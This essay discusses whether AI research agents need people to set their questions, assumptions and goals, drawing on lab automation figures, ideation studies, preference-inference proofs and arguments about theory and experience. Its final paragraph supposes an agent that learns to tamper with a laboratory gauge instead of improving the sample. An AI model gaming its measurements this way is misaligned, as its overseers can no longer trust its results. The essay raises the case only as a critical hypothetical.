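| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates could have risen partly because researchers learned which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The rates also cover only tasks that a person had already decided were worth doing.

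Anthropic's best-known figure also doesn't show who chose the research problems. The company said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It uses "led" for work done under human supervision, and its own models did the rating. An agent can lead a project in this sense by making most of the decisions, without having chosen the project's aim. When Anthropic tested automated alignment researchers, which are agents that work on making AI behave as intended, it gave them ten target failures to work on.

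In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 more open-ended questions, taken from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the two investigations with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome.

These are only two papers, and their authors may have been hard to please because they had already answered the questions in their own way. But the agents had the questions and could run the experiments, so they must have lacked something else, perhaps the judgment to tell a convincing result from a weak one. That would fit TechRadar's report that OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments. It also means giving a system a good question doesn't remove the need for good judgment later.

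### Why people choose the questions

None of these cases shows that machines are unable to choose good questions, because people have other reasons for choosing them.

The simplest reason people set the problems is that they want the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of solving one of their problems at about $10,000, and anyone who spends that much will usually want to pick the problem. People also set the problems in benchmarks because researchers can compare models only if every model attempts the same ones. A model that picked its own problems could do well by picking easy ones.

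Laboratories also deliberately keep people in charge. OpenAI says it wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision, and that how far it goes must depend on whether it can preserve human control. Its statement that people set the priorities therefore partly describes company policy, and could remain true even if its models became excellent at setting priorities.

Some evidence suggests that ability matters too. iXBT reports that OpenAI's researchers mostly credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who work on safety and later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who work on pretraining, the first stage, said they had developed solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

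OpenAI's staff also think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions. They are not neutral judges of this, though one of them doubted the advantage would last long.

Blind comparisons of research ideas are better evidence. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford recruited over 100 language processing researchers to write project ideas and to review ideas without knowing who had written them. The reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the human-written ones but slightly less feasible. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct.

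The same group then tested whether the ideas led to good research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or the model, and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. Ratings fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. This erased the model's earlier lead, and on many measures the human ideas now scored higher.

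A likely reason is that reviewers can see how well an idea works only after the project is finished. If so, the model was better at writing ideas that looked promising than at coming up with ideas that worked. The same problem could affect any program that uses a language model to rate how interesting ideas are before anyone has carried them out.

The study may understate what both current AI systems and human experts can do. Its model dates from 2024 and is far behind current ones, and most of the experts thought of their ideas specifically for the study, so these may not have been their best. The researchers also set the topics in advance, all of them about ways of prompting language models, so the study only compares ideas within a field that people had already decided to investigate.

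Machines have also started to help with the earlier choice. The newsletter dlscience describes OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures from recent mathematics papers. A small OpenAI model labels which are still open and scores how interesting they are. This is a practical use of predicting mathematicians' taste, since a high score can direct a system towards a problem that no person singled out for it. But mathematicians had written all the conjectures and thought them worth putting in a paper, so the model is choosing from a list that people had already narrowed down.

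## Arguments about whether the assumptions and goals must come from people

However often people choose the questions, their record can't show that they have to. That would take an argument, and the most common one is a regress:

1. Every learner needs a bias.
2. If a machine learned its bias, it did so under some objective and with the help of some earlier bias.
3. That chain has to start somewhere, and in AI systems it starts with something a person chose.
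4. So the preference for some patterns over others must come from people.

The online essay *The illusion of unsupervised learning* argues that there is no such thing as unsupervised learning. It defines supervision as anything that steers a model, including the mere existence of data. It counts clustering as supervised too, because an expert first has to choose the numbers that describe each item.

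The proofs about prediction support the need for a bias, and every AI system so far has started with a person. But the conclusion requires that the bias could only come from a person, and the essay itself contains a counterexample. It treats evolution as supervision because traits that helped organisms survive became more common while others disappeared, so a child who learns a new task quickly is relying on a very long chain of supervision. If evolution counts as supervision, then supervision doesn't require a person, and if it doesn't count, then people learn without supervision. In both cases, a learner can have good biases that nobody chose.

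### How far the comparison with evolution holds

*Reward is enough* (2021) suggests that maximising different rewards in different environments may explain abilities as distinct as echolocation in bats, whale song and tool use in chimpanzees. Bats evolved echolocation without anyone specifying that they should attend to echoes. This shows that such a process can work, but evolution took billions of years and a vast number of organisms, so it doesn't show that repeating the process would be practical.

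Organisms also evolved in a world that nobody designed. In simulated evolution, a programmer usually has to write the world, and a detail such as a maze's outer wall can determine whether the search succeeds. Robots and automated laboratories would avoid part of this problem because they learn from the physical world.

Unlike a bat, an AI system has a builder, so even if the builder chose only a rule such as "copy whatever keeps running", the system's assumptions and goals would trace back to a person. In that sense, though, the claim is true of everything people make. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, applies to AI a point the philosopher Zina Ward made about science. Values influence which research projects people take up, so "every part of science is causally downstream of values", but Ward considers this too obvious to be interesting.

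A system whose assumptions and goals came from people doesn't necessarily keep needing human input. Someone who teaches a child to read doesn't have to pick every book the child later reads, and nobody had to advise AlphaZero on its moves after its developers programmed in the rules of chess.

The origin of a goal also does not determine what a learner ends up pursuing. *The illusion of unsupervised learning* describes pleasure as a simple proxy for survival. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweet food, which was useful when food was scarce, but the same taste now leads people to drink 40 grams of sugar at a time, when doing so no longer helps them survive. A machine whose goals developed through a long process of selection might likewise look for patterns that its builders never had in mind. This possibility weakens the regress argument, but the patterns might not be useful to anyone.

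### Worth depends on a purpose

A second argument leaves origins aside:

1. A pattern is worth finding only relative to some purpose.
2. Data alone don't contain a purpose.
3. Only people can supply one.
4. So people must specify which patterns are worth finding.

Whether an AI system needs people to specify which patterns are worth finding depends on whose purpose the patterns serve. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to finish its rounds on as little electricity as possible. It benefits from discovering that crossing a rough patch of floor uses extra power, and nobody has to tell it to look for rough patches. The vibration data that reveals those patches might also show that the building is slowly sinking. The owners would badly want to know that, but it doesn't affect the robot's score.

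A pattern can be worth finding for the robot's objective without people making it so. Whether a pattern is worth finding for people does depend on them, almost by definition, since what matters to the owners depends on facts about the owners. But those facts could influence a machine without anyone stating them, for instance if it learned from how owners react to cracks in a wall.

### Are learning algorithms value-laden in principle?

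The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson makes a related argument in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024). She sets aside prejudiced data and the failings of individual engineers, and asks whether values are part of how the algorithms themselves operate. Sterkenburg reconstructs her reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Data never settle a general conclusion, so a learning algorithm needs further standards, such as simplicity or consistency with accepted theories.
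2. Nobody can cleanly separate the purely scientific standards from social and political ones.
3. So no learning algorithm is free of values, even in principle.

One of her examples is a sleeping drug that regulators approved although its trials ignored metabolic differences between men and women. As a result, women took doses that were too high. Treating the male body as the standard simplified the analysis but introduced a social assumption.

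Johnson also argues from the cost of mistakes. An image program that detects people needs to be more reliable in a self-driving car than in an office, where it only switches on the lights. Some invented numbers make this precise. Let p be the probability that a shape is a person, and suppose that failing to stop for a person is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing. The car should then stop whenever

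1000 × p > 1 × (1 − p), which means p > 1/1001, or about 0.1%.

If the two mistakes are equally annoying in the office, the lights should come on when p is above 50%. The program can learn a lot about p from the pictures, but it can't learn from them how annoying each mistake is.

Sterkenburg replies that many assumptions have ordinary scientific reasons. His example is a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits on mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. They gave it a convolutional design because they believed that a shape's position mostly doesn't matter, and they relied on that belief for the sake of accuracy. Ravit Dotan had argued in 2021 that we can't use accuracy to choose between hypotheses without further assumptions, which makes social and practical values natural candidates to fill the gap. Sterkenburg answers that beliefs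 about the subject matter can fill it too. He adds that if Hume was right that no such belief has an ultimate justification, social values can't provide one either.

But Sterkenburg doesn't claim that algorithms are free of values. LeCun's team trained the network on squared error because their training method needed a measure that changes smoothly, and a simple count of wrong digits changes in jumps. Nothing about digits made squared error the only reasonable choice. He thinks such practical choices are inevitable, and that in real projects it is hard to separate designing an algorithm from deciding what problem it should solve.

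He seems right that assumptions about the world don't all reduce to social values. But this debate settles less about whether people are necessary than it might appear to, because it concerns engineers' reasons for their choices, and both sides assume that engineers make those choices. A program could have tried many error measures and settled on squared error by itself. It would be harder for a program to decide how bad each mistake is, because when mistakes hurt people, the answer depends on what matters to those people.

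### Learning what people want from what they do

A machine might learn such costs by watching careful drivers. The general argument is that people's behaviour reflects what they want, so a machine that observes it can learn which patterns matter to people without anyone specifying them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is an attempt to do this by inferring the rewards that would explain people's actions.

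Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer what a person wants. People don't always act in their own interest, so the machine has to infer both a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions. It observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

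Suppose a player has three possible moves. A win counts as +1 for someone who wants to win and −1 for someone who wants to lose.

| Move | Chance of winning | Expected reward if the player wants to win | Expected reward if the player wants to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| B | 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 10% | 0.1 | −0.1 |

A rational player who wants to win looks for the highest expected reward and plays A. A perfectly irrational player who wants to lose always picks the move with the *lowest* expected reward, and therefore also plays A. The same thing happens in every position of every game. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

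(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so the two players always behave identically, although they want opposite things.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't help much, because "a win is +1, choose the highest" and "a win is −1, choose the lowest" take about equally long to write down. If the first were two bits shorter in some programming language, a prior like Solomonoff's would make it four times as probable as the second. But the second could be shorter in another language, and no further observation would change the ratio, since both explanations predict every move equally well.

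Some explanations are even simpler and less helpful. A person might want nothing and act purely from habit, or want only to do exactly what they do. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and these contain little more. A realistic explanation is more complex because it also has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine.

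The proof already assumes that the machine can predict the person's behaviour perfectly, so collecting more data can't solve the problem. The potential harm is also large. However the machine acts, under at least one reward function consistent with everything it has seen, its actions fall short of the ideal by at least half as much as the worst possible actions would.

Asking people what they want doesn't distinguish the rational player from the perfectly irrational one, because answering is also an action, and both would say that they wanted to win. Evolution doesn't rule out the irrational player either, because natural selection acts on behaviour and the two players behave identically.

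Examining how a person reaches a decision is more promising. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. If we could see that she used the odds of the cards and not Bob's manner to decide, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards. This is the same problem as deciding whether a network's internal state represents only dogs or also badly lit horses.

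People judge each other's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and they hope a machine would need only a few of these plus enough data. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the player who wants to lose. It would not rule out someone who wants only to do exactly what they do, so a machine would need other assumptions too. But such assumptions are general, so someone could build them in once without listing any patterns worth finding. Language models presumably also learn some of them from text in which people explain one another's behaviour. Those assumptions still come from people, although nobody had to write them down for the machine.

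This argument comes closest to establishing a permanent limit, because more computing power would not remove it. The limit applies only to learning people's real preferences from their behaviour alone, and people face it too. A machine can still predict which theorems mathematicians will single out, as Gangloff's model does fairly well. The limit matters when the machine has to judge whether those are the theorems that would serve the mathematicians' purposes.

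### Theories that go beyond the data

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, doubt that prediction can produce new knowledge at all:

1. AI systems make predictions from past data.
2. New knowledge sometimes requires acting on a belief that the existing data don't support.
3. So AI systems can't produce such knowledge, and people have to supply the new theories.

Felin and Holweg's main example is heavier-than-air flight. Before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903, most attempts at powered flight had failed, so a program that extrapolated from those attempts would have predicted another failure. The Wrights had a theory of what a flying machine needed, and they used it to decide which experiments to do. Felin and Holweg call the gap between a belief like the Wrights' and the available evidence a "data-belief asymmetry".

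They also compare how children and language models learn. At 20,000 words a day, a child hears about 36.5 million words in five years. They estimate that the largest language models of early 2024 were trained on about 13 trillion tokens, over 350,000 times as many. This is good evidence that children bring something to learning language that those models lacked. But that could be a set of biases from evolution, and the comparison doesn't show that a machine couldn't have them.

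The weakest step in Felin and Holweg's argument is the claim that AI systems rely on past data. That is true of a model that only imitates text, but AlphaZero generated its own data by playing against itself. Felin and Holweg also write in a footnote that machines can't "easily" replicate the human use of theory, which is a weaker claim than saying machines never will.

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a more detailed version of the argument in *LLMs can't jump*. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction infers a general rule from many cases, and deduction works out what follows from a rule. *Abduction* invents an explanation for something surprising, as when someone finds one lawn wet on a dry morning and concludes that a sprinkler was on. He thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but that their structure makes them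 incapable of the abductive "jump" to new basic assumptions.

His case study is general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. In Newton's theory, all objects fall alike only if the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Experiments had confirmed this equality to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A program that learned by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have had almost none to reduce.

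Einstein started instead from a thought experiment. In 1907 he realised that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Conversely, a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space would see objects drop to the floor just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy grants that a language model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory from Einstein's assumptions, and might have caught the mistake that delayed him by two years after 1913. But he argues that it couldn't have come up with the equivalence, because Einstein got it by imagining physical sensations rather than by rearranging existing text.

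The lack of an error signal is a strong objection to programs that only try to predict observations, but a weaker one to programs with other objectives. In 1907, Newton's gravity, which acts instantly across any distance, conflicted with the new theories of electromagnetism, which used fields. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could have found such an inconsistency, and an objective that penalised contradictions between theories would have given it something to reduce. He replies that finding a contradiction is different from resolving it. A program that looked for short descriptions might also have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan rather than curved space, because curved space makes the theory more complicated before it makes it simpler. However, novelty search got robots through a maze where they similarly had to move away from the goal before they could reach it.

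Zahavy's evidence also comes from a single discovery, and much of it is Einstein's descriptions of his own thinking. A direct test would be to train a language model only on text from before 1907 and see whether it proposes that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Success without any simulator would be strong evidence against his view, but failure would be weaker evidence for it, because far less text survives from that period than current models train on.

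More recent evidence partly supports the sceptics. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report what they call the largest evaluation so far to involve working scientists. Their conclusion is about present systems. In mathematics, GPT-6 Astra has since contradicted the expectations of Erdős and his co-authors, although they had posed the question. The observation most damaging to Felin and Holweg's position would be a system that repeatedly backed hypotheses that went against the existing evidence, designed experiments to test them, and turned out to be right.

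Zahavy proposes giving machines interactive *world models*, here meaning simulated environments in which a program can act and see what happens, for example by cutting an elevator's cable. He doesn't conclude from his argument about language models that people must supply the theories. He limits his proposal to the physical sciences.

### Rewards from the environment

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, agree that imitating people isn't enough but are more optimistic. They predict that AI agents will acquire superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. The rewards would come from the environment instead of from "human prejudgement" (*Reading Notes of Welcome to the Era of Experience*), a person's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its effects. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, they say this era began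 with AlphaProof, which learned from a proof checker.

Suppose an agent designs metal alloys. Engineers could rate its designs, but they would probably mark down a good one that looked absurd. If the agent is instead rewarded for the strength of a finished sample, it can learn something that no engineer knows. This is the best argument for Silver and Sutton's approach. It has some support from the study in which experts' ratings of research ideas changed after other researchers had carried them out. The approach also answers part of Felin and Holweg's objection, because an agent that runs experiments isn't confined to past data.

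But although the environment supplies the measurement, it doesn't determine that strength is the goal. The sample also has a weight, a price and a colour, so a person may still have to choose which property to reward. An agent could instead have a reward that nobody selected for its usefulness, such as its own survival. It would then have a purpose of its own, but there would be little reason to expect its discoveries to matter to people.

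AlphaProof is a favourable example because it is very hard to get a wrong proof past a proof checker. It is easier to get a false reading from a laboratory gauge, so an agent asked to make a metal stronger might learn to tamper with the gauge instead. If agents with years of experience in medicine or engineering mostly learned to cheat in this way, or never got beyond what people already knew, that would be strong evidence against Silver and Sutton's view.
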